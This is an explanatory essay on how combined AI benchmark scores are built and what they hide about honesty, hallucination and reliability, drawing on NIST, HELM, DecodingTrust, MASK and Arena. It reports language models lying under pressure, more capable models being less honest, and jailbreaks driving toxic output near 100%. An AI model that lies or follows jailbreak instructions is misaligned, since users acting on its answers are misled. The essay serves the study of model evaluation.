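# Combined Benchmark Scores and the Trustworthiness of AI Models

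## What combined scores measure and what users need to trust

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) found that the language models Minimax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did poorly on a test of factual reliability, although in November 2025 both had strong scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a single number for general ability. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that ranks below the leaders on many general tests, scored well on the reliability test.

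A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring what a model produces. An evaluator who runs several benchmarks can publish each result separately or combine them into one number, such as a weighted average. That number is a combined score, and the results that go into it are its components. The Intelligence Index had ten components at the time, including graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, programming and customer-service tasks. The index measures capability, meaning how well a model performs tasks when only success counts. In an average, a high result on one component makes up for a low result on another, so two models with the same combined score can differ on every component.

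Developers put combined scores in launch announcements, buyers use them to draw up shortlists, and journalists use them to report who is ahead. Researchers also use them to guide their work. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) observed in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* that benchmarks encode values and priorities, and so point the field towards what it should improve. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), public evaluators such as Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Arena do much to shape how people see model performance, and the great majority of their tests concern reasoning, coding, mathematics or work with images and other media.

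Few buyers have time to read forty tables, so it is reasonable to want a single score, and an average is nearly enough for choosing a decent all-round assistant. But a nurse or lawyer who is about to act on a particular answer needs to know whether that answer is safe to use and, if it isn't, whether anything will warn them.

### The properties that matter to a user

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. If a pharmacist asks a model 100 questions about drug doses and it gets 80 right, its accuracy is 80%. That figure doesn't show whether the model gave wrong doses for the other 20 or said it didn't know. The difference matters to the pharmacist because a wrong dose could harm a patient, whereas getting no answer is only inconvenient.

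Such an admission is an abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know. Jackson and colleagues illustrate it with a question about the heating value of coal coke, whose correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A model that answers 28.0 is wrong, while one that says it isn't certain of the value without checking a source has abstained. Their hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model gave a wrong answer, so if the pharmacist's model got 15 doses wrong and abstained on five, its rate would be 75%. Other tests define the rate differently. The software company Vectara, for example, measures how often models introduce false information when they summarise documents. Stanford HAI gives rates of 1.8% to 5.4% for the top 15 models on Vectara's test and 22% to 94% for 26 models on AA-Omniscience, but the two ranges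 are not directly comparable.

A model is honest when it says what it believes, even if that belief is false. *MASK*, a benchmark Scale Labs built with the Center for AI Safety, defines belief in a way that can be tested. The testers ask the model a plain question three times in a neutral setting, then ask two related questions. If all the answers are consistent, the testers treat them as the model's belief. Separately, they pressure the model to claim otherwise, for example by asking it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the belief and as honest if it matches.

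Scale Labs uses the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%, as one of its examples. Suppose a model answers 13% whenever anyone asks neutrally. If a user presses it to make the figure look better and it still answers 13%, the answer is honest but false, and an accuracy test would fail it. If the model changes its answer to 11.4%, the answer is dishonest, but the test would pass it because it happens to be true.

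The published honesty score is the share of cases in which the model did not lie, so it includes evasive replies and cases in which the testers found no stable belief. Together, these two groups make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses, depending on the model. A model that scores 90, with 30% of its responses in these two groups, would have given a plainly honest answer in only 60 cases out of 100.

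Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. If only six in ten are correct, it is overconfident. A well-calibrated model can still often be wrong. One that gets half its answers right and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its user at least knows to check everything. Jackson and colleagues use the word more loosely, to mean a model's tendency to hold back when it lacks the answer.

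A model is reliable if it behaves consistently across repeated runs and small changes in conditions, and if its failures are predictable. Suppose an accounts department uses a model that books the same invoice correctly nine times and to the wrong account on the tenth. The clerk can't tell which run to check. Another model fails on every handwritten invoice but never on a printed one. If a tenth of the invoices are handwritten, both models are right 90% of the time, but the department can make up for the second model's failures by sending handwritten invoices to a person.

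Speed affects whether people can use an answer, but it gives them no reason to believe it. A dispatcher on an emergency line, for example, cannot wait two minutes for a reply, however well founded. How much speed matters depends on the setting, and Liang and colleagues give mobile applications as an example where efficiency may matter more.

### The NIST characteristics

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, drew up a broader list for its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter on the subject, names seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

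- valid and reliable: objective evidence shows that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions
- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected events, and returns to normal afterwards
- accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and somebody answers for it
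- explainable and interpretable: people can find out how the system reached an output and what the output means for its purpose
- privacy-enhanced: it helps to safeguard people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over their own data
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, and lists accuracy under them. It doesn't list honesty, abstention or calibration separately, perhaps because it was writing about all kinds of AI systems, for organisations that have more to consider than a language model's answers.

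NIST writes that trustworthiness "is only as strong as its weakest characteristics". A weighted average works in almost the opposite way, because excellent security can make up for unfair treatment. NIST lists highly secure but unfair systems as undesirable, along with accurate but opaque ones. It leaves the choice of measures and their exact thresholds to human judgement.

The characteristics can also conflict. An organisation may have to give up some predictive accuracy to make a system interpretable, or some interpretability to protect privacy. Where data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, which affects decisions about fairness. Measurement can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but NIST does not expect it to settle what to do, because that depends on the values at stake in the particular use. NIST asks whoever decides to do so openly and be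 able to justify the choice.

In a 2024 experiment described by Stanford HAI, Kemmerzell and Schreiner found some evidence of such trade-offs. They trained image classifiers on four sets of face data and tried to improve one property at a time. Adding noise during training to protect individuals' data cut accuracy by up to 33 percentage points, and no method improved fairness, privacy, explainability and robustness together. Small face classifiers differ greatly from general chatbots, so the experiment shows that these properties can conflict, but is weak evidence of how much they do in current language models.

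A comparison of 11 language models by Cecchini and colleagues (2024), also in Stanford HAI's survey, comes closer to measuring what users need in order to trust a model. The models' ranking depended on the measure. GPT-4 led on robustness, with 0.91 out of 1, while the much smaller Llama 2 7B led on avoiding toxic output, with 0.98. Mistral 7B did well on robustness but scored only 0.39 on avoiding toxic output.

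NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) may soon change. It now carries a notice that a revision is in progress, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

### Measuring several properties side by side

Liang and colleagues built the HELM evaluation in 2022 because most earlier collections used one measure for each dataset, usually accuracy, and tested matters such as toxicity on separate datasets. HELM applied seven kinds of measure to the same tasks: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. The team was able to measure 98 of the 112 combinations of these measures with 16 core scenarios, and ran 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions. Before HELM, developers and other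 researchers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of the core scenarios, and the original papers on two major models, Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model, had no datasets in common.

The side-by-side design showed things that an accuracy table could not. Liang and colleagues found that calibration got worse as accuracy improved on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, but that the two improved together on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across all the scenarios, which supports using single scores, but there were large exceptions. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, was the third most accurate on NarrativeQA, a test of story comprehension, with 72.6%. Its score fell to 38.9% when the team counted its worst result over small changes to the text, such as typing errors.

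HELM's makers listed measures of trustworthiness among the things it still lacked. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) partly filled that gap for two OpenAI models, the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It tested toxicity, stereotype bias, privacy, machine ethics, fairness and three forms of robustness, using both ordinary and hostile prompts. GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard benchmarks, but more vulnerable to "jailbreaks", which are instructions written to get round a model's restrictions. For both models, the probability of toxic output stayed below 32% on ordinary prompts and rose to almost 100% on hostile ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it followed misleading instructions more precisely. If they are right, the weakness came from a skill that would raise GPT-4's score on a capability test.

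*TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to models from many more developers. According to the review *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024), the project set out principles for eight dimensions of trustworthiness, tested 16 models on six of them with over 30 datasets, and found a positive correlation between trustworthiness and usefulness. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a retrospective on six years of a workshop on trustworthy language processing, describes DecodingTrust and TrustLLM as snapshots of a single point in time. The models of early 2023 are several generations old, so a profile of GPT-4 from that spring is no guide to what a hospital can buy now.

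Public attention, meanwhile, went to the single indices. Even safety results now often appear as one number. Stanford HAI, for example, charts the mean score on HELM Safety, a later HELM suite that covers social bias, self-harm, harassment and hostile conversations, among other topics. Most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98, so close together that Stanford HAI doubts whether the tests can still distinguish them.

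### What developers report

A buyer who wants more detail than a combined score depends on the results developers publish, which cover capability more fully than responsible AI. Stanford HAI surveyed the reported results of seven prominent models released in 2025, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all leading developers reported results on capability benchmarks such as GPQA (graduate-level science) and SWE-bench Verified (software repair). Most results were missing for nine responsible AI benchmarks, which cover matters such as bias, security, factuality and manipulation. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of them. The 2024 and 2025 editions of the survey had already reported the same gap.

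Developers run internal evaluations, hire people to attack their own models and test for alignment, as Stanford HAI acknowledges, so empty cells do not prove neglect. But developers rarely disclose the results on a common set of tests. An outsider can check that one model beats another at mathematics, but must largely take each company's word about bias or resistance to misuse. Factuality is a partial exception, since independent evaluators now test many models on it.

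Some of the gap exists because certain properties are hard to measure the same way for every use. A fairness measure that works for a hiring tool may not suit a diagnostic one, so an evaluator who wants a single figure for every buyer has a reason to leave fairness out. That reason is weaker for how well a model refuses dangerous requests or resists jailbreaks, which Stanford HAI considers more uniform across uses. Developers still differ widely in whether and how they report these properties.

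## How a combined score is computed and what it hides

To compute a combined score, an evaluator puts the components on one scale, gives each a weight, and adds up the weighted results. The choices at each step can change which model ranks first, even if everyone accepts the underlying test results.

Take two invented models with scores from 0 to 100 on four properties:

| | Reasoning | Honesty | Reliability | Speed | Plain average |
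|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 50 | 70 | 85 | 75 |
| Model B | 75 | 90 | 85 | 50 | 75 |

Model A reasons better and answers faster, while model B is more honest and more consistent between runs. If the honesty score is the share of test cases in which a model did not lie, A lied five times as often as B, a difference that a buyer cannot see from the combined score of 75 alone.

### Putting the components on one scale

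Tests produce results in different units. A science test gives a percentage, while a speed test gives tokens per second (a token is a piece of text about as long as a short word). Before adding the two, the evaluator has to decide what speed should count as 100 points.

One simple way to score speed is to express each model's speed as a percentage of the fastest model's. Suppose the fastest model writes 200 tokens a second. Model A writes 170 and model B writes 100, so their speed scores are 85 and 50. Then another company releases a model that writes 400. The speed scores of A and B fall to 42.5 and 25, and their averages fall to 64.4 and 68.75. B now leads by more than four points, although neither model has changed. A loses more because more of its total came from speed.

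Jumps of this size do happen. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* at one time listed Mercury 2 at 939 tokens a second, more than twice the 436 of the next model, HyperNova 60B. If each model were scored as a percentage of the fastest model's speed, HyperNova would score 46 with Mercury 2 on the list and 100 without it. The company's Intelligence Index avoids this problem because it does not include speed.

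One component of the index, AA-Briefcase, does pose a similar difficulty. It gives models tasks from office projects that run over several simulated weeks, and grades them partly by comparing two models' work and picking the better. Artificial Analysis turns these comparisons into an Elo rating, a system best known from chess, which has no natural zero or maximum. To fit the rating into the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. Ratings of 500 or below count as 0, and ratings of 2,500 or above count as 1. The scale is anchored by fixing the rating of GPT-5.5 at its medium setting at 1,000, which converts to 0.25.

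Artificial Analysis also freezes each model's rating when the model enters the index, so adding a strong model cannot lower the ratings of those already there. But the frozen ratings can diverge from the current ones over time. Raschka (2026), who lists index scores in a gallery of model designs, warns that rebuilding the total from the published parts may give a slightly different number.

Scaling also changes how much a component affects the combined score. Most recent models score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety. If an evaluator gave that benchmark a quarter of the weight, the gap between those two scores would be worth only two points out of 100. The evaluator could stretch the scale so that 0.90 became 0 and 0.98 became 100, but then doing badly on a few questions would lower a model's combined score as much as a serious weakness in another component.

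### Weights as exchange rates

In the example, equal weights make a point of speed worth as much as a point of honesty, so they are less neutral than they may look. Model A is 40 points behind B on honesty and 15 behind on reliability, but it is 20 ahead on reasoning and 35 ahead on speed, so the differences cancel out.

If the evaluator weights reasoning at 40% and the other three properties at 20% each, A leads 79 to 75. If honesty gets the 40% instead, B leads 78 to 70. A team that checks every answer with its own software might reasonably prefer the first set of weights, while an advice line for tenants might reasonably prefer the second.

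The Intelligence Index works the same way with more components. Version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026, has nine evaluations and four categories worth 25% each. AA-Omniscience, which tests factual reliability, enters as two components, accuracy and non-hallucination (100% minus the hallucination rate). The last column of this table, derived from the weights, shows the improvement that raises a model's index by one point if nothing else changes.

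| Category | Component | Weight | Worth one index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 15% | 133 Elo points |
| Knowledge Work | AutomationBench-AA (tasks across business apps) | 5% | 20 points |
| Knowledge Work | GDP.pdf (questions on long professional documents) | 5% | 20 points |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source software) | 15% | 6.7 points |
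| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a computer's command line) | 10% | 10 points |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | 6.7 points |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset (research-level physics) | 10% | 10 points |
| General | AA-Omniscience accuracy | 10% | 10 points |
| General | AA-Omniscience non-hallucination | 5% | 20-point fall in hallucination rate |
| General | HLE-Diamond (expert-level exam questions) | 10% | 10 points |

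A developer can therefore gain one index point by cutting a model's hallucination rate by 20 percentage points, by getting 10 more factual questions in every 100 right, or by improving 6.7 points on FrontierCode. The weights don't measure how hard each improvement is to make. But a developer who could make only one of them, and cared only about the ranking, would have no reason to prefer the fall in hallucinations.

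The two AA-Omniscience components can also offset each other. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 40. Its hallucination rate is 20%, and it earns 5 index points for accuracy and 4 for non-hallucination. A second model answers 60 correctly, gets 16 wrong and abstains on 24. Its hallucination rate is 40%, and it earns 6 points for accuracy and 3 for non-hallucination. Each model gets 9 points from the two components, although the second gives 60% more wrong answers. Some users would accept six more errors for ten more correct answers, but a pharmacist checking doses probably wouldn't.

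In version 5 of Artificial Analysis' index, a model that never hallucinates scores five points higher than an otherwise identical model that always does. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4%, which earns it 4.8 of those five points. But when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched this version in October, Argon came sixth with 50. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. If Argon had given a wrong answer every time it lacked the right one, its score would have been about 45.

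Non-hallucination is almost the only part of the index where the way a model fails affects the score, though certain faults on AutomationBench-AA and FrontierCode reduce the score for a task or an attempt to zero. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that the index may not apply directly to every use. The low weight on hallucination becomes a problem when buyers treat the index as a guide to which model they can trust. The index is influential. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, which reported Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead with 65, described it as a scorecard that both Anthropic and Google cite.

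### Adding up the results

Very different category scores can produce the same total. In Raschka's snapshot of 2 November 2026, Mistral Large 4 has an index score of 26.0, with category scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Going by the total alone, a buyer who wanted help with office documents would underrate the model, and a laboratory that wanted it for scientific work would overrate it.

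Two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, are a real example like A and B. Both scored 53 on version 4.3 of the index, which Artificial Analysis published in September 2026. Astra scored higher on Terminal-Bench (59.1% to 52.0%) and AutomationBench-AA, while Fable scored higher on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. Fable also cost more than twice as much to run, averaging $7.63 a task against Astra's $3.26.

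Compensation can also happen within a component. The AA-Briefcase rating combines the share of a task's requirements that a model met, the quality of its analysis and the quality of its presentation. Good presentation can therefore partly make up for an unmet requirement before the rating enters the index.

An evaluator who wants to limit how much high scores make up for low ones can use the geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores together and takes the fourth root. Very low scores reduce this mean much more than they reduce an ordinary average. If model A's honesty score were 5 instead of 50, its ordinary average would be 63.75 and its geometric mean only 41. With A's actual score of 50, however, the geometric means are about 72.9 for A and 73.2 for B. A's weak honesty score puts it only slightly behind B because B also has a 50, for speed. The formula penalises slowness and dishonesty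 equally, so an evaluator who thinks one is worse still has to weight the scores accordingly.

### Win rates and preference ratings

Some rankings avoid the problem of scale by ignoring the size of the differences between models. To compute a mean win rate, an evaluator finds the share of other models that a given model beats on each component, then averages these shares. Speed can be measured in tokens per second and honesty in percentages, because the evaluator only needs to know which result is better.

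Model A beats model B on reasoning and speed but loses on honesty and reliability, so each has a win rate of 50%. Their win rates would stay the same if A's honesty score fell from 50 to 5, because the method ignores the margin of each win. A user harmed by a dishonest answer may care mainly about how large the honesty gap is.

A mean win rate also depends on which other models are included. Suppose model C is added, with scores of 80 for reasoning, 40 for honesty, 60 for reliability and 60 for speed. A beats C on all four, while B beats it only on honesty and reliability. The win rates are now 75% for A, 50% for B and 25% for C. Adding C, the weakest of the three, has broken the tie between A and B in A's favour. If C had instead scored 70, 60, 80 and 45, B would have led A by the same margin.

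Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, ranks models by what people prefer. A user types a request, sees two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and votes for one. Arena then fits ratings to the votes, so that the difference between two models' ratings predicts how often people will prefer one to the other. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 20-point lead means about 53 wins in 100.

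If users preferred model A to model B in 60 comparisons out of 100, A's Arena rating would be about 70 points higher. The rating would not show whether they liked A's reasoning, speed or tone. It also would not show how many of the winning answers were false, since a voter who asks about an unfamiliar point of law often cannot tell a real precedent from an invented one. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese-language summary of Arena's ratings, states that they reflect users' subjective preferences and are not a test of absolute ability.

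In the last full week of November 2026, IT之家 reported Gemini 4 Carbon first in Arena's overall ranking with 1,527 ± 10 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520 ± 5. No OpenAI model was in the overall top ten, although GPT-6 Astra had come within a point of the lead on the Intelligence Index a month earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1,502, tied within the margins of error with Claude Opus 4.6, a much older model from the same company. On Arena's separate list for web design, Fable 5.2 was first and Astra sixth. People who wanted a web page evidently judged the models differently from people with general requests.

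### What Arrow's theorem implies

The trouble that model C caused is an instance of a general result. The economist Kenneth Arrow, writing about elections in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), considered rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings into one overall ranking. For AI models, each component supplies a ranking in place of a voter. Arrow's conditions then become:

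- if every component puts one model above another, the overall ranking does too
- the overall order of two models depends only on how the components order those two, whatever happens to a third
- no single component settles the overall ranking regardless of all the others

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all these conditions when there are three or more models, so any method that combines only rankings must violate at least one of them. Mean win rates violate the second condition, which is why C could determine whether A or B ranked higher.

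Arrow's theorem applies less directly to weighted averages, because they use the size of the scores as well as their order. If the scales are fixed, the comparison between A and B never depends on C. But the evaluator then has to decide how much speed is worth a given amount of honesty, and the theorem provides no way to decide this. Scoring speed relative to the fastest model also makes the comparison between A and B depend on other models again, as it did when the newcomer with 400 tokens a second was added.

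The theorem also does not imply that all combined rankings are arbitrary. If one model is best on every component, any sensible rule ranks it first. The conflict arises only when components disagree, so its practical importance depends on how often they disagree about real models.

### How much the order depends on the tests

BenchHub, a collection of 54 existing benchmarks with about 839,000 questions, provides one estimate of how often the order of two models depends on the subject. Its makers had a language model label the questions by subject and skill, then compared 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on a sample of them. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), the paper on the project, found that 31 of the 105 pairs of models (29.5%) changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports.

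That figure counts every reversal, however small, and the labelling model identified the subject correctly in only about 87% of the cases the team checked. Still, *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) found substantial differences within subjects between models with nearly equal totals. Among pairs of models whose overall accuracy on the English questions differed by no more than five percentage points, the median gap in the total was 1.24 points. When the gaps in individual subjects were averaged for each pair, the median was 4.70 points. A buyer who treated such models as interchangeable would often be wrong about their performance in the subject the buyer needed.

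The same team drew sets of 1,000 questions in four ways, a hundred times each. One way was random, one balanced the subjects, and two copied the mix of subjects in Chatbot Arena and in MixEval, another general benchmark. In English, a model's accuracy varied by an average of 3.39 percentage points depending on the sampling method. Humanities and social science make up 25.5% of the Arena questions but more than half of those in MixEval and in MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, even though people use all three to summarise general ability.

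The most useful result for a buyer may be an exercise in choosing a model for a legal chatbot. Qwen3-30B came first when the team selected questions that required legal knowledge, reasoning and free-form answers, whereas the larger Qwen3-Next-80B had come first on a general set with balanced subjects. The same two models led both lists, so a buyer who relied on the general ranking would have made a small but possibly expensive mistake, since larger models usually cost more to run.

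*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026) shows how weights affect the answer to a question much closer to trust. The researchers tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations with teenagers and adults, using 809 measures of behaviour drawn from 26 benchmarks. Positive measures record whether a model did something helpful, such as encouraging a student to reason independently, and negative measures record whether it avoided something harmful, such as making a lonely user more dependent on it.

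The team first counted every conversation equally. This gave large benchmarks more influence: a single one supplied 109 of the 349 negative measures, and another supplied 74, so the two made up more than half of the negative score. The team then gave every benchmark equal weight. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from second place to fourth on avoiding harm, and Claude Sonnet 5 rose from fourth to second:

| Harm avoided (% of conversations) | Every conversation equal | Every benchmark equal |
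|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3 | 58.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6 | 59.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8 | 55.9 |

Neither method is neutral. The second method gives every benchmark equal weight, but two of the benchmarks contain only one negative measure each, so each of those measures counts as much as all 109 in the largest benchmark combined.

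In the new order, less than one percentage point separates the three models ranked just below Terra, so it would be unwise to make much of Luna's fall. Terra came first under both methods, and DeepSeek V4 Flash came last, far behind the rest. On the positive measures, reweighting did not change the order. But when every conversation counted equally, Terra led Luna on those measures by only 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 points behind to 1.7 ahead. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that leaving out either of the two largest benchmarks put Luna ahead.

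They also compared the ranking on each benchmark with the ranking on all the others, using rank correlation, which runs from -1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For positive measures the median was 0.73, so the benchmarks mostly agreed. The main exception was the financial benchmark, at -0.57, where models that did well elsewhere tended to do badly. GLM-5.2 ranked ninth of the ten models on the positive measures overall but first on support for creative work. Because the conversations were simulated and a language model judged them, these figures don't directly measure effects on real people. The judge agreed with the majority view of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

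Rankings of current leading models also differ when evaluators choose different components. SuperCLUE, a Chinese combined score, covers agentic programming, mathematical reasoning, very long documents, exact instructions and control of hallucinations. According to HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon led SuperCLUE's November 2026 ranking with 73.62, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol with 71.76. A month earlier, Sol led Argon by five points on the Intelligence Index. The evaluators may have run the models at different settings, so the choice of tests may not explain all of the reversal.

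The components of an index can also change within a few months. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave its largest weight, 20%, to GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, but it had removed the test by the end of October. Non-hallucination had a weight of 4% in June, so a model had to cut its hallucination rate by 25 percentage points to gain one index point. GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting scored 53 in September and 57 in October, under different versions of the index. Someone who compared the two scores without checking the versions would conclude that the model had improved.

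## Whether more capable models are also more honest and safe

Models that do well on graduate-level science questions usually do well on programming and mathematics too. When test results rise and fall together like this, a combined score hides very little, because a model's rank on one test predicts its rank on the others. Capability tests come close to this pattern. The evidence on whether more capable models are also more honest and safe is much more mixed, and the answer can depend on which models researchers include or which formula they use for the score.

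### The shared capability factor

Principal component analysis can show how much a set of tests has in common. Each model is a point on a chart with one axis for each test, and the first principal component is the direction in which the points spread out most. If models that score high on one test also score high on the others, the points lie close to a sloping line, and a model's position along that line summarizes nearly all its results. The first component then explains a large share of the variance, meaning that most of the spread is along the line.

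Here is an invented example with six models and two tests:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 1 | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| Small 2 | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Small 3 | 24 | 20 | 44 |
| Large 1 | 80 | 84 | 164 |
| Large 2 | 82 | 82 | 164 |
| Large 3 | 84 | 80 | 164 |

The first component explains 99.7% of the variance in this table because nearly all the spread comes from the gap between the small and large models. The component amounts to the sum of the two scores here, so it is the same for all three large models, even though the two tests rank them in opposite orders. A buyer can use it to tell the weak models from the strong ones, but not to choose among the strong ones.

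The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also rests on the idea of a single underlying ability. Its makers had to deal with the fact that many models have never taken the same tests, since evaluators retire easy tests and add harder ones. The index works like the methods exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, on the same scale, and predicts a model's score from the difference between them:

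predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − d)))

Here a is the model's ability, d is the test's difficulty, and s is the slope, which measures how sharply the test separates models near that difficulty. The predicted score is 50% when a model's ability equals the test's difficulty, and it rises towards 100% for more able models and falls towards zero for less able ones. A computer program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes whose predictions come closest to all the known scores.

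Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a new model scores 88% on a hard one, and neither has taken the other's test. A third model scores 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. If s is 1 for both tests, the third model is two units more able than the old one, and the new model is two units more able than the third. The new model is therefore four units ahead of the old one, and the formula predicts that it would score 98% on the easy test.

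Epoch AI gives a score of 146 to the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 151 to Gemini 3 Flash from December 2025 and 155 to Gemini 3.1 Pro from February 2026. Such scores make it easy to follow progress over the years. But the formula represents each model's ability as a single number, so, as with an average, models with different strengths can get the same score. Their differences then appear only in the gaps between predicted and actual results.

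A recent audit of cybersecurity tests found a strong common factor but also showed that few conclusions can be drawn from it. For *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on 23 tasks from eight benchmarks, a total of 48,662 questions. The models ranged from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to small models that specialise in security. The first component explained 95.25% of the variance, which suggests that most of the tasks measure the same broad kind of performance.

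The team then used Kendall's tau-b to compare the rankings from two pairs of tasks that test much the same skill. This rank correlation is based on how many pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings and how many are in opposite orders. The values were only 0.29 and 0.24. Ten models make 45 pairs, so if there were no ties, about 16 pairs were in opposite orders in the first comparison and 17 in the second. The six invented models above have a similar tau-b, 0.20, despite their 99.7%. In the audit too, the wide range of models may well account for part of the high figure.

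Berriche and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to scoring. Some tasks give partial credit, while others mark each answer right or wrong. The tasks also treat aliases differently. Security firms often have different names for the same group of hackers, so a model that names the right group may be marked right on one task and wrong on another.

Some errors were cruder, such as RedSage-Bench stopping a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the benchmark recorded an empty reply. Once the team let the model finish, its score rose by 85.9 percentage points. A buyer looking for a security model could easily mistake such an error for a lack of skill. When the team ran all eight benchmarks under one standard procedure, nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark.

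### Safety tests that follow capability

Capability benchmarks share a common factor, and safety benchmarks may share it too. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and others, tested for this by computing a capability component from ordinary benchmarks and correlating each safety benchmark with it. If the correlation is high, a developer can improve the safety score by building a more capable model, and the safety benchmark adds little to what a capability index already shows. The term "safetywashing" refers to presenting such an improvement as progress in safety.

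A low correlation with general capability is only a partial reason to favor a benchmark. It shows that the benchmark measures something else, which could be a real safety property or just noise.

Scores on benchmarks that reward knowledge tend to rise with capability. One such benchmark is TruthfulQA, which measures how readily a model gives plausible but false answers. At first, larger models did worse on it because they repeated common misconceptions more often. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) recount in *The MASK Benchmark* that scores began to rise with scale once models grew even larger.

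In the MASK paper, Ren and colleagues distinguish a model's capabilities, such as its knowledge, from its propensities, or tendencies to act in certain ways under certain conditions. Honesty is a propensity. They criticise developers for treating tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty, citing Anthropic's 2023 definition of its honesty evaluations as an example. A model can score higher on such a test by learning more facts while remaining just as willing to state a falsehood when doing so suits the task. Wrong answers given from ignorance are a separate problem, which depends largely on how tests score a model for declining to answer.

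### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

MASK compares the claims a model makes under pressure with the beliefs it states in a neutral setting. Another language model extracts the definite claim from each answer, and ordinary software checks whether the claims match.

Most of the pressure to lie is indirect. In 27% of the cases in the private test set, the model's instructions state facts but encourage it to tell the user something different. The testers don't need to ask what the model believes in these cases because the instructions already contain the facts. Other cases test whether a model will invent statistics or stand by a falsehood it has already told. About half of the disinformation cases directly request a falsehood, compared with 15% to 25% in the other groups.

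The researchers excluded prompts that might change what the model believes, such as ones that claim new evidence, because a model that believed the evidence wouldn't be lying. They also excluded obvious role-play. The test covers only false statements, so it doesn't detect when a model misleads by leaving something out. Human verdicts on 150 examples matched the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases. That is accurate enough to detect large gaps between models, but small gaps may be unreliable.

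No model shown in the original study was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Grok 2 lied in 63.0%, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%.

### Whether honesty improves with scale

Ren and colleagues also compared 27 models from five families by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Models trained with more compute tended to hold more correct beliefs, with a rank correlation of 0.87 between compute and accuracy. They also tended to be less honest, meaning they were more likely to say something they didn't believe, with a correlation of -0.60 between compute and honesty.

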